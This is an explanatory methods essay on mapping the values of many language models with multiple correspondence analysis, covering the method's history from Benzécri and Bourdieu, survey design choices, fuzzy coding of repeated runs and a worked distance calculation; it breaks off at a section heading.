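# Mapping the values of many language models with correspondence analysis

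## Why map the values of many models, and where the method comes from

Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) is a statistical method for tables in which each row is a respondent and each entry is one of a few possible answers, such as "agree", "disagree" or a refusal. It places respondents who answered alike close together on a map, and orders the map's directions, called axes, by how much of the spread between respondents each one captures. Sociologists have used it since the 1970s to find the main oppositions in a population from the answers themselves. When the respondents are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the questions are about values, the map is called a value space.

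Models differ partly because of how developers make them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further, for instance on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Either stage can affect how the model answers a question such as whether work is a duty towards society. When many models answer the same value questions, what few dimensions do they differ along? Can we find those dimensions from the answers, or do we need a theory to supply them?

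### Maps with axes fixed in advance

Most existing work starts from a theory of values, usually through a questionnaire, a standard list of questions about what people find important or right. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. In 2026 The Economist gave it to 25 leading models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, says the magazine used questions already known to be good at telling people apart. The answers place each model on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival", a concern with basic needs, to self-expression. The full survey has more than 200 questions, but ten are enough to place a respondent on the map, according to *ai values*, a small web app that draws the same map. Tunguz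 (2026) notes that most models landed in the self-expression half. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 landed very close together, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, landed far apart.

Other studies fix different axes. Several have plotted models on the Political Compass, an online test with one economic and one libertarian-to-authoritarian scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition, benevolence and security. The study had five language models label each survey question with the values it measures. All five put the question of how important friends are under both stimulation and conformity, so an answer to it counts towards both scores. An advantage of this approach is that each score has a defined meaning before anyone collects answers. But one could reasonably have expected friendship to go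 under benevolence, and if a label is wrong, the scores based on it will be wrong too.

Fixed axes let a researcher compare models with people, and one study with the next. But these axes describe how people differ, and a map that uses them shows only the part of the difference between two models that lies along those axes. Suppose forty models agree about religion and self-expression but disagree sharply about the treatment of animals, which none of the ten questions covers. They would form one tight cluster on the map, and a reader would conclude that they hardly differ.

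There is some evidence for this worry. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and used principal component analysis, a relative of MCA for numerical scores, to find the dimensions. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. Toward one end, models more readily attribute bodily sensations and inner experience to themselves, and toward the other, they give more socially desirable answers. Plisiecki and colleagues remark that such a dimension seems unlike what one would expect from human answers. A researcher who had scored the same models only on the traits named in the questionnaires could easily have missed it.

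That study used a different technique, and many of its questionnaires concern personality or emotion, so it did not produce a value space in the sense used here. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply MCA to many models' answers to questions about values. The closest is *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which applies MCA to human survey respondents and to a language model's imitations of them.

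### What counts as a value

A model's "values" here are regularities in how it answers value questions. Using the word does not imply that the model cares about anything or has beliefs. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition to study the conversations of Anthropic's Claude models. They count as a value any normative consideration that appears, from observable patterns in the responses, to influence a response to a subjective question. Their method captures a much wider range of values than a questionnaire does. They extracted 3,307 distinct values from hundreds of thousands of real conversations, while a survey offers a handful of answers to questions that somebody else wrote.

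The word "regularities" matters because a single answer can result from how the question was formatted. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked models 5,760 versions of each question they took from the European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey. The versions differed in language, the order of the answers, the symbols that marked them and the last character of the prompt. They started with over thirty models and gave all 24 questions to the seven most consistent. Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer on a five-point scale only 59% of the time on average. Yet on some questions the answers hardly varied. For example, the most common response of each of the seven models, in all eight languages, was to reject favouring men over women for jobs. By the definition above, a model can therefore have a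 value on some questions and hardly any on others.

### From Benzécri's tables to Bourdieu's maps

Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) extends correspondence analysis, which was developed by the French mathematician Jean-Paul Benzécri. He taught mathematical linguistics at Rennes from 1963, and his student Brigitte Escofier-Cordier wrote the first dissertation on the method in 1965, using texts as data. Correspondence analysis treats the rows of a table of counts as a cloud of points and finds the directions in which the cloud stretches furthest. If the rows and columns were unrelated, the cloud would shrink to a single point, so its shape describes how the table departs from independence.

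Limn's *Mapping the social world from aggregates to individuals* recounts an early example, Benzécri's analysis of the 1969 presidential vote in the twenty districts of Paris. As expected, the first axis set the two classic right-wing candidates against the communist, and so wealthy districts against working-class ones. The second, less obvious axis set Michel Rocard, whom middle-class intellectuals supported, against Louis Ducatel, the candidate of artisans and small shopkeepers. This split within the middle class emerged from the vote counts, and Benzécri had not specified it in advance.

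Benzécri made this a principle. Murtagh (2008), in a review of Le Roux and Rouanet's *Geometric Data Analysis*, quotes his slogan: "The model should follow the data, not the reverse!" Limn also reports that critics found the principle naive, because whoever chooses the variables and categories has already made a hypothesis. The critics were right about that, and the same applies to language models, since a questionnaire without questions about animals can't produce an axis about animals. With MCA, researchers don't have to name the dimensions beforehand, but they still have to choose the questions.

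The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used more ordinary statistics before he turned to correspondence analysis. His books of the 1960s are full of contingency tables, which cross two variables and count the cases in each cell. *Les Héritiers* (1964), for example, includes the statistician Alain Darbel's calculations of how likely children from each social category were to reach university. Bourdieu grew dissatisfied with taking variables two at a time. In *La Distinction* (1979), he objected that relating political opinion to sex, then to age, then to religion tends to hide "the complete system of relations" behind each separate correlation. Lebaron (2009), in *How Bourdieu “Quantified” Bourdieu*, describes his turn to geometric methods as a deliberate response to such shortcomings. Bourdieu still accepted regression for questions that suit it, such as which factors determine pupils' results at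 school.

The new approach first appeared in "Anatomie du goût", a 1976 article by Bourdieu and Monique de Saint-Martin, and then in *La Distinction*. The data came from a survey of 1,217 people about their tastes in music, food, furniture and the like. Rouanet, Ackermann and Le Roux (2000), in *The Geometric Analysis of Questionnaires*, stress that the table had changed, with individual people as rows and their properties as columns, whereas Benzécri's Paris table had whole districts as rows. Such a table yields two clouds, one of people and one of properties, which must be read together. Readers of the 1976 article could do this by laying one transparent sheet over another.

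Two details of that work matter for mapping models. First, Bourdieu let only the questions about taste determine the axes. He added age, education, income and father's profession afterwards as supplementary points, which are placed on the finished map without influencing it. If the educated and the uneducated then fell in different regions, it could not be because education had helped determine the axes. Second, on the map of the upper class, Bourdieu drew outlines around university teachers and around heads of businesses, but not around executives, because they were scattered over the whole plane. Rouanet and colleagues point out that the executives' average would have been near the centre and hidden this spread. An average could also hide the spread of a developer's models if they lie as far apart as the two DeepSeek models on The Economist's map.

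From the late 1970s Bourdieu and his colleagues used MCA proper, which applies the algorithm of correspondence analysis to a table with a column for every possible answer to every question. MCA soon became standard in France for analysing questionnaires. *Charting fields and spaces quantitatively* notes that the Leiden school of psychometrics in the Netherlands developed the same method independently and called it homogeneity analysis. The wider family of methods that treat data tables as clouds of points is now called geometric data analysis.

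### Fields, and why a map suits them

Bourdieu's interest in these maps was both theoretical and practical. In *The Logic of Fields*, Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992) define a field as a network of objective relations between positions. A person's position depends on the amount and mix of capital they hold, where capital is any resource that counts in that field, such as money, a degree, a reputation or, in the right setting, a knowledge of Greek. They compare a field to a game in which every player has piles of tokens, with a different colour for each kind of capital. Two players with equally many tokens can still be far apart if one is rich in money and poor in education and the other is the reverse. This is true even if the two never meet, because field theory, as the social-science site Politika puts it, defines people relative to one another independently of their interactions.

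A map made by correspondence analysis works in much the same way, which is why Bourdieu favoured it and called it a "relational technique". A coordinate means nothing by itself, and the information is in the distances between points. The centre of the map is the average of the respondents in the table, so every point can move if some respondents leave or others join. A model in the middle of a value map is therefore average for that set of models, which doesn't make it neutral.

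### What carries over to models

MCA can be applied to language models as readily as to people, because it needs only a table with respondents in rows and answers in columns, and the arithmetic is the same whatever produced the answers. Closely related mathematics underlies latent semantic analysis, a technique from 1990 that places words and documents in a common space, and the recommender systems that place shoppers near products they might buy. This overlap does not seem to confirm Bourdieu's picture of society, since the procedure returns axes for almost any table, even one filled with random answers. Researchers still have to find out what the axes describe.

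The sociology is harder to transfer. Bourdieu and Wacquant say that a collection of comparable units is not necessarily a field. It is a field only if there are "effects of field", meaning that what happens to an object in the space depends on more than the object's own properties. Bourdieu doubted that the choirs, theatre groups and reading clubs of a French region formed a field. The major American universities probably do, because the relations between them have effects inside each one. Language models would show such an effect if one model's answers changed because of where other models stood. This could happen through their developers, who compete and may want their products to differ. But then the companies would be the players in the field, with capital and something to compete for, and the models would be closer to the goods they sell. A value space alone cannot show whether the models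 form a field, because two models can lie close together through rivalry, imitation, shared training text or coincidence.

The sociologists Rama and Airoldi (2025) go further in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*. They argue that the output of chatbots shows a "habitus", Bourdieu's term for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their place in society and that link their tastes across different domains. The analogy is partly right, because training does leave a model with lasting dispositions, but it is weaker on the links between domains. *Machine Bias*, a study of how language models answer opinion polls, found that their answers vary little on any one topic and that the direction in which they deviate from people's answers changes at random from topic to topic. Someone speaking from a definite social position should lean more predictably. This finding is compatible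 with the strong common dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, because they compare models with one another, whereas *Machine Bias* compares models with people. Models may well differ from one another in an orderly way that matches no human social position.

Bourdieu's theory also guided the collection of the data, though, so anyone who drops the sociology loses that guidance. *Correspondence Analysis and the Construction of Social Fields* emphasises how much field theory contributes to data collection, before any computation, and warns of the misunderstandings that arise when users of the method forget this. Bourdieu had reasons to ask about furniture and music, and to ask those particular people. Someone who maps language models has no comparable theory for choosing the models and questions in the table, and has to justify both choices in some other way.

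## Choosing the models, the questions and the way answers are recorded

MCA does not correct a badly built table, so the first axis may reflect the order of the answer options or the number of models one company has released.

### What a row stands for

The simplest table has one row per model. All of the variance lies between models, so the axes can only describe how models differ. A researcher can also give each run, meaning one pass through the whole questionnaire, its own row. Forty models with 20 runs each make 800 rows, and the axes then describe both differences between models and variation within each model. For example, if half the runs listed the answer options in reverse order, one axis could separate those runs from the others.

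When models answer consistently, the mixture probably does little harm. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar online political questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each with identical prompts. In an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, differences between models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation. But each of these scores combines many answers, so much of the random variation cancels out. The table for an MCA holds single answers, which vary more. One row per model therefore seems the better default, and the runs can be added to the finished map as supplementary points.

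Personas are an easy way to get more rows. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as, say, a retired farmer or somebody who puts tradition first, and 20 models with 30 personas each make 600 rows. Most of the variance would then probably lie between personas, and the first axis would describe how models in general portray the beliefs of farmers, students and executives. This axis might also exaggerate the opposition between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists "over-coherence" and a restricted range of answers among the faults of simulated survey respondents. Simulated conservatives, for example, may be more uniformly conservative than real ones.

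Models' internal activations also provide evidence that prompted and unprompted values are partly different. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 26,334 real user queries related to values, with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that here told the model to prioritise a certain value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they averaged the model's internal activations over the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over the answers that did not. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state, and adding it while the model is answering makes the model express the value more strongly.

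The prompted and unprompted directions for the same value overlapped, so Han and colleagues removed the shared part from each. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompted direction raised scores on Schwartz's six-point questionnaire by 2.21 points before the removal and 1.62 after it, while the unprompted direction's effect fell from 1.74 to 0.47. So a prompt seems to add something that unprompted answers mostly lack. Part of this addition was similar for all ten values. Han and colleagues link that part to following instructions in general, because it also made a model more likely to follow an instruction about grammatical gender in a translation task. Their main experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and their checks went up to 32 billion, which is small by current standards. If the result holds for larger models, a map of personas partly measures how closely each model follows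 the instruction to adopt a persona.

The effect of a persona can also depend on the language of the questions, so a researcher cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, first without a persona and then with five Argentine political identities, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. Without a persona, Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between any two languages, but it did under four of the five identities. For a map of models' own values, the active rows should therefore be models without personas. Persona rows can be supplementary, and the distance from a model to its "traditional" version would show how far the prompt moves it along the dimensions on which models differ without personas.

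### Near-duplicates

Models of one family share training data, methods and sometimes a parent model, so they are not independent evidence. Of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, eight come from OpenAI and four from Meta. An MCA with those 26 rows would give OpenAI 31% of the weight. The centre of the map would lie closer to OpenAI's models, and an axis might do little more than separate them from the rest. Some of the eight are very similar. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had the same average economic score on the Political Compass to two decimal places, and their social scores were less than half a point apart on a scale from −10 to 10.

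One remedy is to keep a single model per family and drop the rest. Another is to give rows unequal weights, which MCA allows because all its averages and variances can be weighted. The 26 models come from 14 developers. If every developer gets the same total weight, each OpenAI model counts for 0.9% and the only model from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, counts for 7%. This is sensible for a map of developers' choices, but odd for a map of the systems people use. A third remedy is to make one model per family active and the others supplementary. This seems the best default, because every model still appears on the map and the analysis is easy to repeat with a different active model.

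The researcher should fix the families before seeing any answers, using what is known about the models' origins. If six companies had independently arrived at the same values, removing models because they answered alike would delete an important finding from the table. Models that share a name can also answer differently. In *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, Hanna and Hanna (2026) ran a French version of the Political Compass 20 times on each of 11 models. Grok 4.2 differed significantly from every other model on both axes, including Grok 4.1. Both versions in a pair like that should be active.

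A study also has to make clear which model each row describes. Hanna and Hanna used public chat interfaces, some of which select the model automatically, so their row for ChatGPT may mix GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoided this by recording the exact model identifier the provider returned with every call.

### Choosing the active questions

Choosing the active questions, whose answers determine the axes, by theme is safer than using a whole questionnaire. A researcher could list the themes on which models might differ, such as work, religion, family, punishment and animals, and then find about the same number of questions for each. Ready-made tests are rarely balanced this way. Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, 18 concern personal and social values, 14 economic policy and five religion. If all 62 were active, the statements on personal and social values would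 account for 29% of the total variance and those on religion for 8%, provided that at least one model chose each of the four answers to every statement.

Questions with more possible answers get more weight in the analysis. When each model gives one answer per question, a question with K categories in use contributes (K − 1)/Q to the total variance, where Q is the number of active questions. A ten-point scale therefore has nine times the weight of a yes-or-no question. Researchers usually group long scales into three or four bands before the analysis, so that all questions have a similar number of categories.

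Rare answers cause trouble because MCA places them far from the centre. The squared distance of a category from the centre is 1/f − 1, where f is the share of models that chose it. With 40 models, this distance is 1 for an answer that 20 models choose and 39 for an answer that only one chooses. A single unusual model that gives several rare answers can therefore determine a whole axis, and the map then shows little except how that model differs from the rest. Analysts of human surveys often merge categories that fewer than about 5% of respondents chose. Since 5% of 40 models is only two, a somewhat higher threshold, perhaps four or five models, makes more sense here.

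Answers should be merged only when they mean similar things. "Strongly disagree" can be merged with "disagree", but a refusal belongs with neither. If refusals are rare, it is better to keep them as a separate category and leave that category out when computing the axes. Instructions can also change what "neutral" means. Sakhawat and colleagues told models to answer "neutral" only if they could not reasonably evaluate the statement, so the answer doesn't mean quite the same thing as in a human survey, and merging it with a mild "agree" would be hard to defend.

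At the other extreme, every model answers some questions the same way. Hanna and Hanna found ten of these among their 62 statements. For example, all 11 models strongly disagreed that people with serious hereditary disabilities should not be allowed to have children. Unanimous questions don't affect the directions of the axes, so dropping them changes only the map's scale. A pilot with a few varied models can identify them before the expensive data collection starts. But keeping only divisive questions hides how much the models agree on, so the unanimous ones should be listed next to the map.

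### Forced choice, scenarios and free text

In a forced-choice question, the model picks one of the listed answers, so each answer is already a category. This format needs the fewest resources and makes models easiest to compare, but it can provoke refusals that have little to do with the topic. Hanna and Hanna had to leave out Claude because it did not return the required numbers. Their prompt contained all 62 statements, forbade any explanation and told the model not to answer as a neutral observer. Sakhawat and colleagues presented one statement at a time as part of a standardised survey for academic research. Claude Sonnet 4 answered, and on the Political Compass it was the most stable of the 26 models. The prompt format seems a likely cause of the difference, but we can't be sure because the studies also differed in language and interface.

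In a scenario question, the model reads about a concrete situation and chooses what to do. Han and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, which makes it harder to endorse every value than on a questionnaire. For an MCA, the categories would be the possible courses of action. A choice may depend on a detail of the story, such as who would lose money, so each theme needs several scenarios with different details.

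With free text, the model answers in its own words and somebody labels the result. *Values in the Wild* did this with real conversations. In *Large Language Models Reflect* (2024), models described political figures, and the data are ratings of the moral stance in those descriptions. Free text can express reservations that a scale can't record, but the labeller's mistakes end up in the table. If the labeller is a language model, it may be biased towards some values, and might also favour models from its own family. Researchers should at least compare a sample of labels with human ones, as Han and colleagues did for their classifier.

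The answer format also affects how large a difference looks. When Han and colleagues added the unprompted value directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its answers on the six-point questionnaire moved by 1.74 points, about a third of the range. In a free-form version, which another model scored from 0 to 10, the same intervention moved the answers by 0.98 points, about a tenth of the range. Forced choice may therefore exaggerate differences, or free text may blur them. Mixing formats among the active questions is risky in either case, because an axis could then arise from the format. One could compute the axes from forced-choice questions and add the labels from scenarios and free text as supplementary categories. If an axis really describes concern for animals, for example, the supplementary labels about animals should line up along it.

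### Asking the questions

MCA builds its axes from associations between answers to different questions, so an artificial link between a model's answers can be mistaken for a value. For example, a model that sees its earlier answers may keep later ones consistent with them. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents this. Levy Yeyati and colleagues planned 3,720 separate calls for five models, three languages, four runs and 62 statements, and no call contained an earlier answer. Hanna and Hanna put all 62 statements in one message, so some of the consistency they report within each run may come from presenting the statements together.

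The order of the options can have a similar effect. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 earlier models on questions from the US Census Bureau and found that many answers depended on the options' position and label, with a preference for whichever option was labelled "A". When the order was randomized, the answers came close to chance. Newer models are much steadier, but Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, still found biases like those of human respondents. They tried ten changes to the wording and options of World Values Survey questions on nine models and collected over 167,000 responses. If two models both lean towards the first option, a fixed order will make them resemble each other on every question, and MCA will place them together as if they shared values.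 Shuffling spreads this preference over all the options and so turns it into noise. For a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", only the forward and reverse orders make sense.

Repeated runs are informative only if the model's answers can vary. This depends mainly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 20 runs provide little more information than one. Sakhawat and colleagues used 0.7 and Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 0.5. Either is defensible, but the temperature affects how often a model departs from its most common answer, so it should be the same for all rows where the provider allows it.

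In Hanna and Hanna's data, the average scores of most models settled within 5 to 10 runs, although Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek took longer on the economic axis. Estimating how often a model gives a particular answer to one question takes more runs than estimating an average over many questions. Twenty runs is a reasonable compromise, and they can also cover variations in the prompt. For example, five paraphrases of each question, each asked in two option orders and repeated twice, make 20 runs. Every model should get the same 20 prompts, so that differences between rows can't come from a different mix of prompts.

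A refusal is an answer and should have its own category. If the researcher drops refusals, a model that declines half of the questions will look like one that answers them all, and a model that declines every question will drop out of the analysis, as Claude did in the French study. Technical failures should not be counted as refusals. Eight of the calls that Levy Yeyati and colleagues made to Mistral Large failed because they had exceeded the provider's rate limit. Counting those missing numbers as refusals would have wrongly suggested that Mistral Large was reluctant to answer.

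### Turning 20 runs into one row

The 20 runs now have to become one row. The obvious way is to record each model's most common answer, but this discards a lot of information. Suppose one model agrees in 11 runs and disagrees in nine, while another agrees in nine and disagrees in 11. They are almost the same, yet the table would show them as opposites. Fuzzy coding avoids this by entering in each cell the share of runs that gave the answer. (Statisticians also use the term for measurements that fall between two categories and count partly towards both.)

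The example below uses an invented model and three questions. Each entry shows the number of runs, followed by the share that goes into the table.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work is a duty towards society | 13 → 0.65 | 5 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0.10 |
| Men should have priority for scarce jobs | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| It is wrong to kill animals for food | 8 → 0.40 | 2 → 0.10 | 9 → 0.45 | 1 → 0.05 |

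The row for this model has 12 cells: 0.65, 0.25, 0, 0.10 for the first question; 0, 0, 1, 0 for the second; and 0.40, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05 for the third. The shares for each question add up to 1 and the whole row adds up to 3, the number of questions, just as they would if the model had given a single answer to each. MCA can therefore process the row in the usual way. If one call fails for technical reasons, the researcher divides by 19 instead of 20 for that question. On the question about animals, the model disagreed in nine runs and agreed in eight, so one more agreement in place of a disagreement would have made "agree" the most common answer. The fuzzy row records this near-even split instead of only the most common answer, "disagree".

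The shares are estimates, and with 20 independent runs the standard error of a share of 0.65 is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35/20, or about 0.11. With four runs it would be 0.24. If the 20 runs use only five paraphrases, the uncertainty is greater, because a wording that skews the answers affects four runs at once. A difference of 0.1 between two models on one question therefore means very little, and the map becomes informative only when many such differences point the same way.

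When every model has the same number of runs, the total variance in a table of runs is the variance between models plus the variance between runs of the same model. A fuzzy-coded table of models keeps only the variance between models. If the runs are added to the finished map as supplementary points, the average of each model's runs falls exactly on that model's point. The map then shows whether a model's runs lie close together or, like Bourdieu's executives, are scattered over half the plane.

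A model that answers erratically can land at the edge of the map instead of the middle, and a careless reader would mistake it for a radical. This can happen when almost every other model gives the same answer to a question. The erratic model then puts some of its runs into categories that hardly any other model uses, and those rare categories have a lot of weight. Few models expose the probabilities of their answers, but for those that do, one could enter the probabilities directly and skip the repeated runs. Among the models that Sakhawat and colleagues could access, only the Llama 3 family exposed them for the versions both before and after fine-tuning.

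### How much wording and language matter

Sakhawat and colleagues found that the wording of the introduction had little effect on most scores. They repeated their three tests on seven models with ten different introductions, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". The choice of model accounted for at least 90% of the variance, and the choice of introduction for 2% or less, on every score except the authority score of SapplyValues, where the model accounted for 73%.

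The choice of model still accounts for about 97% of the variance on the economic axis of the Political Compass if one leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast and recalculates from the published means and standard deviations. Grok was the only one of the seven models on the economic right, and it alone is responsible for nearly three quarters of the variance between models on that axis. The more serious limitation is that Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the introduction. They deliberately kept the statements as they were, because a reworded test may no longer measure the same thing.

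Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back. In English, this moved the economic scores of four of their five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. Before the rewording, the five models had spanned only 1.4 points. A shift shared by all models would not distort a map, because the centre would move with them, but some of these models moved much further than others. The two versions ran in separate sessions, so part of the shift may have other causes. Still, the wording of the statement seems to matter a great deal, and the choice between "your view" and "your opinion" hardly at all. Paraphrases should therefore change the statement itself, even if this makes the results less comparable with published scores.

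Language has a comparable effect. All five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but their order changed. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places compared with English, depending on the language and axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all the swaps involved Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five in English and the furthest left in Spanish. On the same axis in French, GPT-3.5, by far the oldest model, moved most, from −5.7 to −0.9. Even without it, three of the remaining six pairs swapped places.

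Some of these reversals are trivial. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, so either could have come first. Translation errors do not explain the overall pattern, though. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found 13 shifts that did not depend on a handful of statements, and 12 remained when the team replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations. On another political test, language still affected the results, but often for different models or in a different direction.

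Han and Liu report an even stronger effect in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. If each combination of model and language had its own active row in a table of these answers, the first axis would probably separate the languages. In contrast, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five Western European languages. This may be partly because the study kept only the six models, out of 15, that passed a robustness test.

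It seems best to compute the axes from answers in one language and add the same models' answers in other languages as supplementary points. Readers can then compare the distance between a model's English and French points with the distances between different models. Averaging over languages is also possible, but a model that gives secular answers in English and religious ones in Arabic would then appear moderate, even though its answers are moderate in neither language.

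### The "machine bias" objection

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bias* that a model's bias changes at random from one topic to the next. If so, there may be no orderly pattern to map, because no axis would connect a model's answers on religion with its answers on taxes.

Part of the answer is that Boelaert and colleagues compared models with people, not with one another, and two models can differ systematically even if both imitate people badly. Other work on simulated respondents has found similar faults. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 experiments in which "digital twins", models given detailed information about particular people, gave answers that correlated with those people's own at only about 0.2. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had partial success in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, where they gave four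 models the profiles of real Europeans and asked for their attitudes to AI. Several of the models largely reproduced the order of age and education groups on the broader questions.

A model's answer can be treated as the sum of the average human answer, a bias that all models share, and the model's own deviation. MCA measures every model from the average of the models, so the first two parts cancel. The shared bias therefore doesn't affect the map, however much it varies from topic to topic.

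The objection does hold if the models' own deviations are just as haphazard. If the questions were unrelated and the number of models very large, the variance of the models' positions along each axis, called the eigenvalue, would be about 1/Q for Q questions. With only 40 models, chance alone makes some axes larger than others. To measure this effect, a researcher can shuffle the answers to each question separately among the models and run MCA on the shuffled table. This preserves how popular each answer is but removes any link between questions. Repeating it a few hundred times shows how large a first eigenvalue chance can produce. If the real first eigenvalue is no larger, the objection holds for that table.

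Nobody appears to have run this test on a large table of models' value answers, but the scores that Sakhawat and colleagues published allow a rough check. If models deviated at random from question to question, a model's economic score on one questionnaire would not predict its economic score on another. Across their 26 models, the average economic scores on the Political Compass and 8Values correlate at about 0.7 when both scales are set to run in the same direction, and at 0.6 without Grok 4. The differences between models are therefore fairly consistent on economic questions.

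Models are much less consistent between themes. For the seven models that received varied prompts, Sakhawat and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.82 between tests of the same trait and 0.18 between tests of different traits. So the sceptic may be half right, in that a model's position on economics does little to predict its position on authority. A map of political values would then need several axes of moderate size, and which came first could depend on how many questions each theme had.

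## Computing the map step by step

MCA is a single matrix decomposition with some rescaling before and after. In a small invented example that can be worked by hand, eight models answer three yes-or-no questions, A, B and C. Models 1, 2, 3 and 4 say yes to A, models 1, 2, 3 and 5 say yes to B, and models 1, 2, 6 and 7 say yes to C. Six of the eight models give A and B the same answer, so A and B have a correlation of 0.5. C is uncorrelated with both. We therefore expect MCA to find one dimension that A and B share and to keep C separate.

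### The indicator matrix

The first step is to build the indicator matrix, a table with a column for every possible answer. A cell is 1 if the model gave that answer and 0 if it didn't.

| Model | A: yes | A: no | B: yes | B: no | C: yes | C: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
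| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Below, n is the number of models (8), Q the number of questions (3) and J the total number of categories (6). The share of models that chose a category is f, which is 0.5 for all six categories here. In a fuzzy-coded table, f is the column average.

### The distance between two models

A question on which two models agree adds nothing to the distance between them. If they disagree, one having chosen a category with share f and the other a category with share f′, the question adds 1/f + 1/f′. The squared distance is the average over all questions, as Le Roux (2023) sets out in the course slides *Geometric Data Analysis*:

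d² = (1/Q) × the sum of (1/f + 1/f′) over the questions answered differently

In the example, each disagreement adds (2 + 2)/3, or 1.33, to the squared distance between two models. Models 1 and 2 gave the same answers, so their distance is zero. Models 4 and 5 disagree on A and B, so their squared distance is 2.67. Models 3 and 6 disagree on everything, which gives the largest possible value, 4.

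The formula comes from the chi-square distance that correspondence analysis uses for any table. The method divides each row by its total, Q, so that the chosen categories have the value 1/Q and the others 0. Two models that disagree on a question then differ by 1/Q in two columns. Each difference is squared and divided by the column's weight, f/Q, so the two columns add 1/(Qf) and 1/(Qf′). For fuzzy rows, the same steps give 1/Q times the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the two models' shares divided by f. In the earlier example, one model agreed in 11 of 20 runs and the other in nine. If all runs split evenly on the question, it adds 0.04 before averaging over questions. It would add 4 if only each model's most common answer were recorded.

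Because f is in the denominator, disagreements involving rare answers count for more. With 40 models, a disagreement on an evenly split yes-or-no question adds 4 to the sum. If only one model answers yes, its disagreement with each of the others adds 41. In *From Correspondence Analysis to Multiple and Joint Correspondence Analysis*, Greenacre justifies the weighting on the grounds that rare categories have low variance and would otherwise hardly affect the distances.

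A rare category doesn't add much more to the total variance than a common one, though. Its contribution is (1 − f)/Q, which Cazes (1977) derived in *Problème sur l'analyse des questionnaires*. With 40 models, this is 0.975/Q for an answer from one model and 0.5/Q for an answer from half of them. Le Roux's main example is a survey of 1,215 people in Britain about their favourite television programmes, films, art and restaurants. Horror films were the favourite of 5% and account for 3.8% of the total variance, while landscape art was the favourite of 52% and accounts for 1.9%.

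A rare category's variance falls on very few models. The one model that gave the unique answer accounts for 0.95/Q of variance, while an evenly split answer puts 0.0125/Q on each of the 40 models, 76 times less. A model with several rare answers, such as one that refuses every question, can therefore dominate an axis. Moschidis warns in *Un traitement de l'analyse des correspondances multiples (ACM)* that rare categories often have a strong influence on the first axes.

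Distances between categories are harder to defend than distances between models. Greenacre points out that two answers to the same question have a squared distance of 1/f + 1/f′ regardless of how respondents answered the other questions, so if all the answers are equally popular, "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree". The first few axes still usually show sensible patterns, which Greenacre calls a paradox. Interpreting the positions of categories along the main axes is therefore safer than interpreting their distances in the full space.

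### Masses, centring and decomposition

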